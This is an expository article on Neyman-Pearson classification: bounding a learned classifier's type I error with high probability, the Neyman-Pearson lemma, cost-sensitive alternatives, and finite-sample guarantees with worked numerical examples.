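# Neyman-Pearson classification: bounding a learned classifier's type I error with high probability

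## Two kinds of error and the Neyman-Pearson rule

Neyman-Pearson classification sorts cases into two classes while limiting how often one of the two possible mistakes occurs. The user sets the highest acceptable rate for that mistake, and the method looks for the classifier that makes the other mistake least often while staying within the limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 for statistical tests in which the tester knows both competing distributions. A classifier has to learn the distributions from a sample, so it can stay within the limit only with high probability. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) lists fraud detection, spam filtering, machine monitoring and disease diagnosis among the method's uses.

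Take anomaly detection, where class 0 holds the normal cases and class 1 the anomalies. A classifier makes a type I error when it puts a class 0 case into class 1 (a false alarm) and a type II error when it puts a class 1 case into class 0 (a missed anomaly). The same names also stand for the probabilities. A classifier's type I error is the share of all normal cases that it flags, and its type II error is the share of all anomalies that it lets through. Each is a rate within one class, so neither depends on how common anomalies are. Total error, the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong, does depend on it:

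total error = (share of class 0) × (type I error) + (share of class 1) × (type II error)

Most training methods aim to minimize total error, which is the average of the type I and type II error rates weighted by class frequency. These weights may not match anyone's view of which mistake is worse.

Tong, Feng and Zhao (2016), in *A survey on Neyman-Pearson classification and suggestions for future research*, illustrate the consequence with a simple example. Each case has a single numerical score. Class 0 scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0,1), and class 1 scores follow the same curve moved two units to the right, N(2,1). The classifier assigns a case to class 1 when its score exceeds a threshold. If the two classes are equally common, total error is lowest with the threshold at 1, midway between the means, where type I and type II error are both 15.9%. To limit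 false alarms to 5% (the limit is usually written α), a user has to raise the threshold to 1.645, which only 5% of class 0 scores exceed. Type II error then rises to 36% and total error to about 21%.

Suppose anomalies make up 1% of cases and both curves stay the same. To minimise total error, a classifier should flag a case only where anomalies outnumber normal cases at that score. Normal cases are 99 times as common, so the anomaly curve has to be more than 99 times as high as the normal one, which happens only above a score of about 3.3. A classifier with that threshold misses about 90% of the anomalies, and its total error is 0.95%, barely better than the 1% from never flagging anything. The 5% limit still puts the threshold at 1.645, because the class 0 curve hasn't changed.

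| Threshold | Type I error | Type II error | Total error, equal classes | Total error, 1% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 36% | 21% | 5.3% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 63% | 32% | 1.6% |
| 3.3 | 0.05% | 90% | 45% | 0.95% |

Tong's *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2013) gives a similar medical example. One tumour in a thousand is malignant, and a detector misses half of the malignant tumours and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. Tong makes malignant tumours class 0 here, so missing one is a type I error. The detector's total error is 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1%, which seems low. Calling every tumour benign would give an even lower total error of 0.1%.

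Limiting the type I error can greatly increase the type II error. Tong and colleagues compared classifiers on gene expression profiles from 246 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, coding the 56 high-risk patients as class 0. Averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data, penalised logistic regression classed 53% of the high-risk patients as low-risk, and a naive Bayes classifier 31%. A Neyman-Pearson classifier reduced this to 3.8%, but it also classed 76% of the low-risk patients as high-risk. Weighted by class size, its total error was roughly 60%, against 20% for logistic regression. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to patients classed as high-risk. It is easier to justify if they receive an extra test than if they receive harsh treatment.

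A trade-off between the two types of error is unavoidable whenever the classes overlap. As Tong points out, if the lowest total error any classifier can reach is 10%, no classifier can have both errors below 10%, because total error is an average of the two.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Sliding a threshold along the score is only one way to meet a limit. A classifier could flag some middle band of scores, or two separate bands, and still raise false alarms on exactly 5% of normal cases. The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best of all these rules. Write p₀(x) for the density of class 0 at a point x and p₁(x) for the density of class 1. The likelihood ratio is

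L(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

and it measures how much more typical x is of an anomaly than of a normal case. Choose a cut-off C so that L(x) > C for at most a fraction α of class 0, and L(x) ≥ C for at least a fraction α. Assign x to class 1 if L(x) > C and to class 0 if L(x) < C. Once the points where L(x) equals C have been dealt with, no classifier with a type I error of at most α has a lower type II error.

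In the running example, the ratio L(x) = e^(2x−2) rises with the score, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. The score threshold of 1.645 corresponds to C ≈ 3.6. The two kinds of threshold are not always equivalent. If anomalies had the same mean as normal cases but a wider spread, the ratio would be high in both tails, and the best classifier would flag very low scores as well as very high ones.

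*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a teaching note by Cosma Shalizi, uses economics to explain why the rule compares the two densities by their ratio rather than by their difference or some other measure. It treats the limit on false alarms as a budget. Adding a small patch around x to the flagged region catches anomalies in proportion to p₁(x) and uses up the budget in proportion to p₀(x). The ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is therefore the gain in detections per unit of false alarm, and the way to catch the most anomalies is to flag the patches with the highest ratios first, until the budget runs out. Around a score of 3, a patch that holds 0.01% of normal cases holds about 0.55% of the anomalies. Around 1.5, a patch with the same share of normal cases holds about 0.03% of the anomalies.

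The proof makes this argument exact. Suppose the likelihood-ratio rule's type I error equals the limit, and compare it with any other rule that meets the limit. The points that the other rule removes from the flagged region have ratios of at least C, and the points it adds have ratios of at most C. It cannot add more class 0 probability than it removes, because its type I error would then exceed the limit. It therefore loses at least as much class 1 probability as it gains.

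C is also the rate at which power (one minus the type II error) rises as the limit on type I error is raised slightly. Shalizi calls this the shadow price of power. If C is 3.6, raising the limit from 5% to 5.1% would cut the share of anomalies missed by about 0.36 percentage points.

Ties need one more step. Suppose a detector gives out only three grades. Among normal cases 2% get the top grade, 8% the middle and 90% the bottom, and the likelihood ratio rises with the grade. Flagging the top grade alone leaves part of a 5% budget unspent, and flagging the middle grade too takes false alarms to 10%. The lemma's solution is to flag middle-grade cases at random, with probability

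(α − P₀(L > C)) / P₀(L = C) = (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.08 = 3/8

where P₀ is probability under class 0. Few people would want a coin toss to decide whether a transaction looks fraudulent, and Scott and Nowak leave randomised classifiers aside, noting that they can bring slightly higher power when the data are discrete. With continuous scores the problem does not arise.

### The oracle classifier and the ROC curve

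The lemma describes the oracle classifier, which has the lowest type II error among all classifiers with type I error at most α. Building it requires knowing p₀ and p₁. It serves as the standard for learned classifiers. A learned classifier's excess type II error is its rate of missed anomalies minus the oracle's.

There is an equivalent way to write it, which matters because many methods estimate the probability that a case belongs to class 1 given its features, and not the two densities. Tong and colleagues show that the oracle flags x when this probability reaches

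D = π₁C / (π₁C + π₀)

where π₀ and π₁ are the class frequencies. With equal classes and a 5% limit, D is about 0.78 in the running example. With 1% anomalies it is about 0.035, so the oracle flags cases that are very probably normal. The classifier that minimises total error uses a cut-off of one half whatever the data look like. D changes from problem to problem, and a Neyman-Pearson method has to find it.

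Each limit has its own oracle, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows them all. It plots type I error on the horizontal axis and the share of anomalies caught (one minus the type II error) on the vertical axis. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, draw it for the same two bell curves. The curve climbs steeply through 1% false alarms and 37% detection, then 5% and 64%, then 15.9% and 84.1%, and flattens towards the top right corner. Its slope at any point is the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so it always bends the same way. The oracle for a limit α is the point where a vertical line at α meets the curve.

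No score can have an ROC curve that passes above the likelihood ratio's. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with $f$-Divergences* (2025) gives a converse. Randomly mixing the best tests with pure guessing can produce every ROC curve, so even a poor score has the same ROC curve as the likelihood ratio with some noise added.

### Putting a price on each error

The main alternative to setting a limit is cost-sensitive learning. The user states what each mistake costs, say c₀ for a false alarm and c₁ for a missed anomaly, and the classifier minimises the expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the decision rule: assign each case to the class with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class for that case. With correct decisions costing nothing, this means flagging a case when its probability of being an anomaly exceeds c₀/(c₀ + c₁), as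 Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) set out in *Imbalanced classification*. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the condition is

L(x) > (c₀π₀) / (c₁π₁)

This is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. When the distributions are known, the two approaches therefore choose from the same family of classifiers, and a suitable cost ratio reproduces any limit on the type I error. In the running example with equally common classes, the threshold is 1.645 when a false alarm costs about 3.6 times as much as a miss. With 1% anomalies, the threshold is the same when a miss costs about 27 times as much as a false alarm.

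On a ROC curve, the weights given to the two errors fix the slope of a straight line, and the classifier with the lowest weighted error sits where a line of that slope just touches the curve. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Reid and Williamson show how to convert between the curve and the lowest weighted error for every weighting. The match between weightings and false alarm rates fails only where the curve has straight stretches, as it does for the three-grade detector. There a small change in the weights makes the false alarm rate jump from 2% to 10%, and no weighting singles out 5%.

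Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, derive the correspondence from constrained optimisation. Attach a multiplier λ to the limit and minimise

type II error + λ × (type I error − α)

For a fixed λ, this is a cost-sensitive problem in which the cost of each mistake is its weight (λ for a false alarm, 1 for a miss) divided by the frequency of its class. The right λ equals the cut-off C, which is 3.6 in the example. *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (Li, Tong and Li, 2020) instead attaches the costs to the error rates, without class frequencies, so the ratio of the false-alarm cost to the miss cost stays at 3.6 however rare anomalies are.

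Finding the ratio requires the distributions, which the user doesn't have. Li and colleagues prove an exact match for practical classifiers too, but it requires building the Neyman-Pearson classifier first. If that classifier puts a threshold t on the estimated probability of class 1, setting c₀ = t and c₁ = 1 − t yields the same classifier. The usual shortcut is to try many costs and keep one whose type I error on spare data falls under the limit. Li and colleagues simulated this with a 10% limit, four learning methods and three data distributions. In nine of the twelve combinations, the chosen classifier's true type I error exceeded the limit in at least 19.5% of 200 repetitions, and in the worst case in 82.5%. These results should not count too heavily against costs, because a threshold tuned the same way has the same weakness.

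Each method has a single number to set, and the choice between them depends mostly on which number the user can state with confidence. Scott and Nowak make roughly this point. The people running a network intrusion detector know how many alerts they can investigate in a day and can choose α to match, but they may have no good estimate of the cost of a missed intrusion. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, makes a similar case for disease screening, where it is hard to put a precise cost on some consequences of a wrong result, such as anxiety and pain. But Li and colleagues cite studies in which domain experts did supply costs, for heart disease and customer credit among others. When costs are available, minimising expected cost addresses the user's actual problem, and choosing a round α such as 5% may address it badly.

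Tong goes further and calls the usual weighing of costs and benefits morally inappropriate in medical diagnosis. This objection is weaker than it looks, because any limit also implies a relative weight for the two kinds of error. With 1% anomalies, a 5% limit treats one miss as being as bad as 27 false alarms. Someone who sets a limit only avoids having to state that weight in advance.

The approaches differ more in how they use class frequencies. A cost-sensitive classifier needs them, and training data often misrepresent them. Scott and Nowak point out that engineers who collect examples of machine faults may have to break machines on purpose, so the share of faults in their data depends on their budget for breaking machines. Likewise, cancer is more common among patients at a cancer research institution than in the population. The oracle for a given limit doesn't need class frequencies,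 but ignoring them can mislead the person who answers the alarms. At the 1.645 threshold, the false-alarm rate is 5% whatever the frequencies, but about 93% of alarms are genuine when the classes are equally common and about 11% when anomalies are 1% of cases.

When costs are unknown, a common approach, which Feng and colleagues mention, is to weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. In the running example, this moves the threshold back to 1, where the false alarm rate is 15.9%. The weighting keeps the classifier from neglecting rare anomalies but gives no control over α.

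### Which class is class 0

In hypothesis testing, class 0 is the null hypothesis, which is assumed to hold unless there is evidence against it. In anomaly detection, class 0 is normal data, and the limit applies to false alarms. Scott and Nowak use the same convention in medicine, where class 0 is healthy patients and α caps the share of them sent for needless treatment or further screening. They add that the classes may be switched.

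Much of the later statistical literature switched the class labels. Li and colleagues define class 0 as the more important class, and their examples are malignant biopsy samples, legitimate emails and political conflicts. When malignant samples are class 0, a type I error is a missed cancer, which would be a type II error in an anomaly detection paper. Feng and colleagues label the rarer class 0 and call it negative, but warn that medical writers may call the same class positive. Tian and Feng number the classes from 1 and put ill patients in class 1. Simić (2020), in *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers*, keeps 1 for the positive class but limits the false negative rate.

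Instead of the numbered terms, clinical researchers often use sensitivity, the share of diseased people whom a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears. They also set a minimum accuracy, whereas the Neyman-Pearson literature sets a maximum error. Huang, who traces the approach in statistics to Greenhouse and Mantel in 1950, describes the aim as maximizing specificity at a controlled sensitivity, or the reverse. Requiring 95% sensitivity limits type I error to 5% when diseased patients are class 0. Requiring 95% specificity sets the same limit when healthy people are class 0, which is the arrangement used in anomaly detection.

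## Why a learned classifier can meet its limit only with high probability

A user who knows both bell curves in the running example can set the threshold at 1.645 and be certain of a 5% false-alarm rate. With only a sample, the user must estimate the threshold, and a different sample would give a different threshold and so a different false-alarm rate.

The limit applies to the population type I error, which is the share of all normal cases that the classifier flags, but a user can measure only the empirical type I error, which is the share flagged in a sample of normal cases. Scott (2005) points out in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification* that the population error is random because the classifier depends on a random training sample. Rava and Gang (2026) add in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* that keeping the empirical errors under their limits does not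 ensure that the population errors are under theirs.

### Why certainty is out of reach

Scott and Nowak rule out absolute bounds for learned classifiers because an unfavourable training sample, however unlikely, can lead to arbitrarily poor performance.

Suppose that a procedure, given a particular training sample, returns a classifier that flags a point x with probability q, and that q is greater than α. (If the classifier doesn't randomise, q is 1.) A class 0 distribution could put probability 1 − ε on x and spread the remaining ε over the normal cases in that sample. This distribution could have produced the sample, because it gives every normal case in it some probability. The classifier's type I error under this distribution is at least (1 − ε) × q, which exceeds α when ε is small enough. The procedure therefore breaks the limit with positive probability under this distribution.

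The only procedures certain to meet the limit are those that never flag any point with probability above α, whatever the sample. With a 5% limit, such a procedure catches at most 5% of anomalies, wherever they lie, which is no better than flagging 5% of cases at random. In Huang's version of this difficulty, no classifier that approaches the oracle as the sample grows can guarantee the limit at any finite sample size.

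Milder distributions cause the same problem. Suppose 6% of a machine's normal readings come from a self-test that always gives one particular value, and a detector flags any value it has not seen in normal data. If the readings are independent, a sample of 20 contains no self-test 29% of the time, and the detector then exceeds a 5% limit on type I error. With 100 readings the chance of this is 0.2%, and with 500 it is about 4 in 100 trillion, but no finite sample reduces it to zero.

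Even if the scores of normal cases are assumed to follow a bell curve, a learned classifier cannot be certain to meet its limit. If the mean is unknown, a sample centred on 0 could still have come from a curve centred on 3, and a threshold of 1.645 would then flag 91% of normal cases. An engineer who knew that the mean was at most 0.2 and the standard deviation was 1 could set the threshold at 1.845 and be certain of meeting the limit, but that certainty would come from what the engineer already knew rather than from the sample.

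Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, treat the case where the distribution of class 0 is fully known as a separate problem. In that case, a learner can always return a classifier within the type I error limit, and only the type II error remains uncertain. They note that class 0 data are often abundant, as with people in the general population who don't have a disease, so a large separate sample may come close to full knowledge of the distribution.

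### Half of the thresholds exceed the limit

Violations are much more common than in the self-test example when the threshold is chosen in the most obvious way. Tong and colleagues drew 1,000 data sets from the two bell curves of the running example, each with 1,000 points and the two classes equally likely. The raw value served as the score, so there was nothing to train. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold at which the empirical type I error was at most 5%. They then used the true curves to calculate the population type I error of each of the 1,000 classifiers, and only about half had an error below 5%.

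They then tried five-fold cross-validation. They split the normal cases into five parts, computed the empirical type I error on each, and chose the lowest threshold at which the average of the five errors was at most 5%. Again only about half of the classifiers met the limit. Cross-validation helps when a score would otherwise be judged on the cases that trained it, but no training took place here. The average error over five equal parts is the error on the whole sample, so cross-validation gives the same threshold as using the whole sample at once, or nearly the same one if the parts differ slightly in size.

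A data set with exactly 500 normal cases shows where the half comes from. The method allows 25 false alarms among them, so it sets the threshold at the 26th-highest normal score. This threshold is too low (below 1.645) exactly when 25 or fewer of the normal cases score above 1.645. The number scoring above 1.645 averages 25, with a standard deviation of 4.9, or about one percentage point of the sample, and it is 25 or fewer 55% of the time.

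This calculation depends only on the ranking of the scores, so the bell curves don't affect it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general result for conformal prediction, a family of methods that similarly set thresholds from ranked scores. If no two scores tie, the error rate varies between calibration samples according to a Beta distribution, whatever distribution the data come from. For the 26th-highest of 500 scores, the Beta distribution has parameters 26 and 475, a mean of 5.2% and a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points.

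The same calculation for other sample sizes gives these figures:

| Normal cases | Standard deviation of type I error | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 points | 62% | 44% |
| 500 | 1.0 points | 55% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 52% | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.1 points | 51% | practically 0 |

Collecting more normal cases makes the violations smaller but hardly less frequent. To keep most thresholds within the limit, a user has to allow fewer than 5% false alarms in the sample. Tong and colleagues use the ranked scores of held-out normal cases to calculate how many fewer. The simulation is also a favourable case, because fitting the score and threshold to the same data tends to raise the type I error further.

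### Three forms of guarantee

With certainty unavailable, researchers prove one of three weaker statements. Write R₀ for the population type I error of the learned classifier.

- Control in expectation: the average of R₀ over training samples is at most α.
- Relaxed limit: R₀ ≤ α + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for some margin ε.
- Strict limit: R₀ ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ.

The oldest form of control is control in expectation, which limits the average of R₀ over training samples. Huang finds it, mostly unstated, in Greenhouse and Mantel's 1950 work and in several recent papers on medical classification. Scott and Nowak offer it to practitioners who want an absolute bound of some sort. They derive it from a relaxed limit, under which R₀ is at most the limit plus a margin in all but a fraction δ of training samples. R₀ can be as high as 1 in the remaining samples, so its average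 is at most the limit plus the margin plus δ. Training with a limit that is lower than α by the margin plus δ therefore keeps the average at or below α. Conformal prediction also controls an average, and *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that it therefore needs no δ.

A limit on the average type I error suits someone who will use many classifiers. A firm that trains a separate detector for each of 1,000 machines mostly cares about the total number of false alarms, and detectors that run under the limit offset those that run a little over. A hospital that installs a single classifier has no others to make up for it if its error exceeds the limit.

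According to the survey by Tong and colleagues, the work before 2011 that followed Cannon and colleagues' first analysis minimised empirical error under a loosened type I constraint, so its proofs established only a loosened limit. There is a good technical reason to loosen the constraint. The oracle's population type I error is exactly 5%, so in a sample of 500 normal cases its empirical error exceeds 5% about 45% of the time. In those samples, a method that required an empirical error of at most 5% would reject the classifier it is meant to find. Adding a margin to the limit keeps the oracle among the candidates with high probability.

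Kalan and Kpotufe let the margin by which a classifier's type I error may exceed α depend on the number of class 0 cases. They point out that a classifier using this margin can miss fewer anomalies than the oracle, whose type I error may not exceed α. When that happens, they count the classifier's excess type II error as zero.

Scott gives three practical reasons for leniency. A rare bad sample isn't grounds for rejecting a procedure that usually works well. Test data also contain chance error, so they generally can't show whether a classifier meets the limit. And many practitioners would accept slightly too many false alarms if that greatly reduced the number of misses. The first two are reasons to judge classifiers carefully, and a user who needs the limit kept can accept both without wanting it relaxed. Only the third is about what users want, and it depends on how far misses fall as false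 alarms rise. In the running example, going from 5% to 6% false alarms cuts misses from 36% to 33%. Scott proposes scoring a classifier by its type II error plus a penalty equal to the excess over the limit divided by α. Going to 6% would add a penalty of 0.2 and reduce the type II error by only 0.03, so staying at 5% is better even by this lenient measure.

The argument for a strict limit is that users choose α for a reason and should get what they asked for. The survey credits this argument to Rigollet and Tong, who require that, with high probability, a good classifier has type I error of at most α and excess type II error that shrinks at a known rate as the sample grows. Rava and Gang extend the strict limit to both errors at once, with a single δ for the probability that either limit is exceeded.

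A user can turn a relaxed limit into a strict one by setting a lower target. If a procedure keeps type I error below its target plus two percentage points with probability 95%, then a target of 3% keeps the error below 5% with the same probability. But the procedure's type II error then has to be compared with that of the oracle for 3%, which misses 45% of anomalies, while the oracle for 5% misses 36%. The goal in the strict literature is harder to meet, because the classifier must stay within 5% with high probability and its type II error must still approach that of the 5% oracle.

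The table below applies each guarantee to a threshold chosen using 500 normal cases in the running example. Its second column gives the largest number of those cases the classifier may flag.

| Guarantee | False alarms allowed in the sample | Average type I error | Chance that type I error exceeds 5% | Typical type II error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on average | 24 | 5.0% | 47% | 36% |
| 7% with probability 95% | 25 | 5.2% | 55% | 35% |
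| 5% with probability 95% | 16 | 3.4% | 3.5% | 43% |

Control in expectation and a relaxed limit with a two-point margin lead to almost the same threshold, with a difference of one false alarm. *Doubly Robust Calibration* reports a general version of this result, due to Vovk. Split-sample conformal methods, which control the average type I error, also satisfy a relaxed limit with a margin that users can compute. Under the strict limit, violations of the 5% limit are rare, but the classifier misses about seven more anomalies in every hundred.

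Huang applies both control in expectation and a strict limit to data from 64 women with breast cancer (class 0) and 52 healthy controls. The target is 95% sensitivity on average under the first method, and at least 90% sensitivity with probability 0.9 under the second. With only 64 patients, Huang's formula for the second target requires the classifier to detect 61 of them, or 95.3%, so the two classifiers have similar estimated specificities, 38% and 35%. Limits are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the studies also state the form of guarantee and the size of the class 0 sample.

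### What the tolerance covers

Tong and colleagues' algorithm sets both α and δ to 5% by default, which makes them easy to confuse. α is the largest share of normal cases that the classifier should flag as alarms. δ limits the probability that the training procedure produces a classifier that exceeds α. If 1,000 teams each drew their own training sample and ran the procedure with δ at 5%, we would expect at most about 50 of them to get a classifier over the limit. Huang uses δ for the probability of meeting the limit, so a δ of 0.9 in Huang's notation corresponds to 0.1 here.

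*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about conformal methods, where each run with a fresh calibration set gives a different error rate. But a deployed classifier comes from a single run, so its population type I error is a fixed, unknown number that is either within the limit or not. As with a confidence interval, the 95% measures how often the method succeeds. Rava and Gang's definition includes any randomness in building the classifier, so δ also covers the randomness from splitting the data into training and calibration parts.

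δ is the probability that training produces a classifier whose population type I error exceeds the limit, not the fraction of days on which the false-alarm rate will exceed 5%. Suppose a detector's population type I error is exactly 5% and it classifies 1,000 normal cases a day. It will raise about 50 false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 7, so it will raise more than 60 on roughly one day in fifteen even though it meets the limit. A detector whose true rate is 6% always violates the limit, but it will still raise fewer than 60 false alarms on many days.

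A bound on how often violations happen does not limit their size. A guarantee that states only α and δ would still hold if every one of the unlucky 5% of samples produced a classifier that flags nearly everything. Large violations are very unlikely with the strict threshold in the table, where the type I error has about a 0.3% chance of exceeding 6%. That figure comes from the Beta distribution and applies to thresholds set from ranked, independent scores.

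A user can check a deployed classifier on fresh normal cases, but the result is another estimate with its own chance error. Repeating the training is riskier. If each run has a 5% chance of producing a classifier that exceeds the limit, a team that trains on 20 independent samples has a 64% chance of getting at least one. The team is more likely to pick such a classifier if it chooses the one that catches the most anomalies, because a threshold that is too low catches more of them. The original δ no longer bounds the chosen classifier's chance of exceeding the limit, so the team needs either a smaller δ for each run or new normal cases to set the final threshold.

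## Minimising empirical error under a relaxed limit

In 2002 Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel published the first procedure for this problem that came with a theory. The user fixes a set of candidate classifiers before seeing the data. The set might hold 1,000 thresholds on a score, or every straight line that could divide a plot of two sensor readings. The procedure counts each candidate's errors in the training sample and then solves

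minimise R̂₁(h) over the candidates h with R̂₀(h) ≤ α + ε₀/2

Here R̂₀(h) and R̂₁(h) are the candidate's empirical type I and type II errors, and ε₀ is a margin. Scott and Nowak build on this result and call the procedure Neyman-Pearson empirical risk minimisation.

### Keeping the best candidate in the running

The set may not contain the oracle, so the procedure's target is the best candidate, h*, which has the lowest population type II error among the classifiers in the set whose population type I error is at most α. Suppose every candidate's empirical type I error is within ε₀/2 of its population value, and its empirical type II error is within ε₁/2 of its population value. The argument then has four steps.

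1. The population type I error of h* is at most α, so its empirical type I error is at most α + ε₀/2. It passes the relaxed test.
2. The classifier that the procedure returns, ĥ, also passed the test. Its population type I error is therefore at most α + ε₀.
3. Since h* was available and the procedure preferred ĥ, the empirical type II error of ĥ is no higher than that of h*.
4. Moving from empirical to population error costs up to ε₁/2 for each of the two classifiers, so the population type II error of ĥ is at most ε₁ above that of h*.

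If the cut-off were α, an unlucky sample could eliminate h* at the first step, leaving nothing to compare ĥ with in the last two steps.

Because the procedure picks its classifier after looking at the sample, the argument requires the empirical errors to be accurate for all candidates at once, not just for each one separately. This property is called uniform convergence. For example, a classifier with a type I error of 10% has about a 5.8% chance of raising five or fewer false alarms on 100 normal cases. Among 1,000 such classifiers that err independently, about 58 would appear to meet a 5% limit.

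### The margin for a finite set

For a finite set of candidates, two standard inequalities give the margin. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that one fixed classifier's empirical error on n₀ normal cases is off by more than t:

P(|R̂₀(h) − R₀(h)| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2n₀t²)

The union bound then adds up these chances over the candidates. If there are M of them, the probability that any one is off by more than t is at most 2Me^(−2n₀t²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

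t = √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n₀)]

and the margin ε₀ is twice t. Take 1,000 candidates, 10,000 normal cases and a δ of 5%. The sum ln 1,000 + ln 40 is about 10.6, and dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives t ≈ 0.023. The procedure then accepts any candidate that flags up to 7.3% of the normal cases in the sample, and a user who asked for 5% gets a guarantee of about 9.6%.

| Normal cases | Guaranteed type I error, 1,000 candidates | Guaranteed type I error, 1,000,000 candidates |
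|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.6% | 23.7% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| 100,000 | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5% | 5.6% |

Adding candidates only slightly increases the number of normal cases needed, since M enters only through its logarithm, but cutting the margin to a tenth takes 100 times as many cases.

The 9.6% is a loose worst-case bound, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the spread of an error rate near 50%, and a rate near 5% varies much less. By a normal approximation with the same union bound, t would be about 0.009 for classifiers with a type I error of 5%. But the procedure also uses whatever margin the user allows. Suppose the candidates in the running example are 1,000 closely spaced thresholds, and the sample contains plenty of anomalies. Lower thresholds catch more anomalies, so the procedure lowers the threshold until it flags about 7.3% of the sampled normal cases.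 The population type I error will also be close to 7.3%, give or take a quarter of a point. It will almost certainly exceed the original 5% limit, even though δ is 5%, because δ applies only to the relaxed limit.

The same formula, with the number of anomalies n₁ in place of n₀, gives ε₁. In anomaly detection, this is often the weaker of the two guarantees. With 100 anomalies and 1,000 candidates, ε₁ is 0.46, so the guarantee is only that ĥ's miss rate is at most 46 percentage points higher than h*'s.

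### Infinite sets and VC dimension

The union bound fails for an infinite set such as all the straight lines in a plane. Cannon and colleagues measured the size of such a set by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A set of classifiers shatters a group of points if its classifiers can produce every possible division of the group into flagged and unflagged points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the set can shatter.

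Classifiers that flag everything above a threshold have VC dimension 1. They can flag any single point or leave it unflagged, but they can't flag the lower of two points without also flagging the higher. Adding classifiers that flag everything below a threshold raises the dimension to 2. It goes no higher because none of these classifiers can flag only the middle one of three points. Classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line have dimension 3.

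A finite VC dimension V limits how many different results the set can give on a sample. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on n points they produce only n + 1 different divisions, and in general the number grows roughly as n^V. When the user fixes the number of cases from each class in advance, Cannon and colleagues' bound on the probability that either error exceeds its margin is

8n₀^V e^(−n₀ε₀²/128) + 8n₁^V e^(−n₁ε₁²/128)

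The exponentials eventually shrink faster than the powers grow, so for any fixed margins the probability goes to zero as both samples grow. The constants are very large, though. With 10,000 normal cases, a VC dimension of 1 and a δ of 5%, the margin is 43 percentage points, so a user who asks for a type I error of at most 5% gets a guarantee of at most 48%.

Scott and Nowak suggest rounding the classifiers' parameters to machine precision, which makes the set finite. In their example, the two classes are the same size and the user wants both margins to be 0.2 with probability at least 80%. The VC bound for a set of VC dimension 1 requires 97,104 cases, but 1,409 are enough if rounding leaves 2¹⁶ classifiers.

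Scott and Nowak also removed a difficulty that matters when anomalies are rare. If the cases arrive at random, nobody knows beforehand how many will be normal. Cannon and colleagues kept the margins fixed and had to allow for an unlucky split between the classes, which made their bound much weaker and dependent on the unknown class frequencies. Scott and Nowak compute the margins from the observed class sizes, so the guarantee holds for each possible split and therefore overall. In their comparisons, this reduced the required sample by a factor of about 25 to 30 with equal classes, and 15,000 or more when class 0 made up 99.9% of cases.

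### Choosing how complex the classifier may be

A fixed set also limits how good the classifier can be. If every candidate has a straight-line boundary and the oracle flags the inside of a circle, more data won't make the learned classifier match the oracle. A richer set may contain a classifier closer to the oracle, but its margins are wider.

Scott and Nowak let the data settle this. The user lists sets of growing complexity, H₁, H₂ and so on up to H_K. The procedure finds a winner in each set, using that set's own margin, and then picks the winner with the lowest value of

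empirical type II error + ε₁(k)/2

where ε₁(k) is the type II margin for set k. To make the guarantees hold for all the sets at once, they divide δ among the sets, giving a share of 2^(−k) to set k.

With high probability, the excess type II error of the result is at most the minimum, over all k, of the sum of ε₁(k) and the gap between the best candidate in H_k and the oracle. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because the procedure does about as well as if we had known in advance which set gives the best bound. The type I error bound doesn't improve in this way, since it is α plus the margin of the largest set under consideration, whichever set the selected candidate comes from. Scott and Nowak suggest that this is because a type I constraint involves no approximation, so there is nothing to trade off against the chance error.

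The type I margin grows with the number of cells in a histogram classifier. Such a classifier divides a plot of two sensor readings into k × k cells and can flag any combination of them. For 10,000 normal cases and a δ of 5%, the margin rises from 4.0 points with k = 2 (16 possible classifiers) to 12.6 points with k = 10 (2¹⁰⁰ possible classifiers).

If the grid gets finer as the sample grows, but slowly enough, the type I error converges to α and the type II error to the oracle's, whatever the distributions. For any learner, however, convergence can be arbitrarily slow under some distribution, so guaranteeing a rate requires assumptions. Scott and Nowak assume that the density of anomalies is bounded and the oracle's boundary is not too rough. They then analyse decision trees that halve the range of one feature at each split. With d features, both errors of these trees approach their targets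 at a rate of at least n^(−1/(d+1)), close to the best possible n^(−1/d). Both rates are slow, since with ten features, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data under the first and 1,000 times as much under the second.

### One score, and a dial for the constraint

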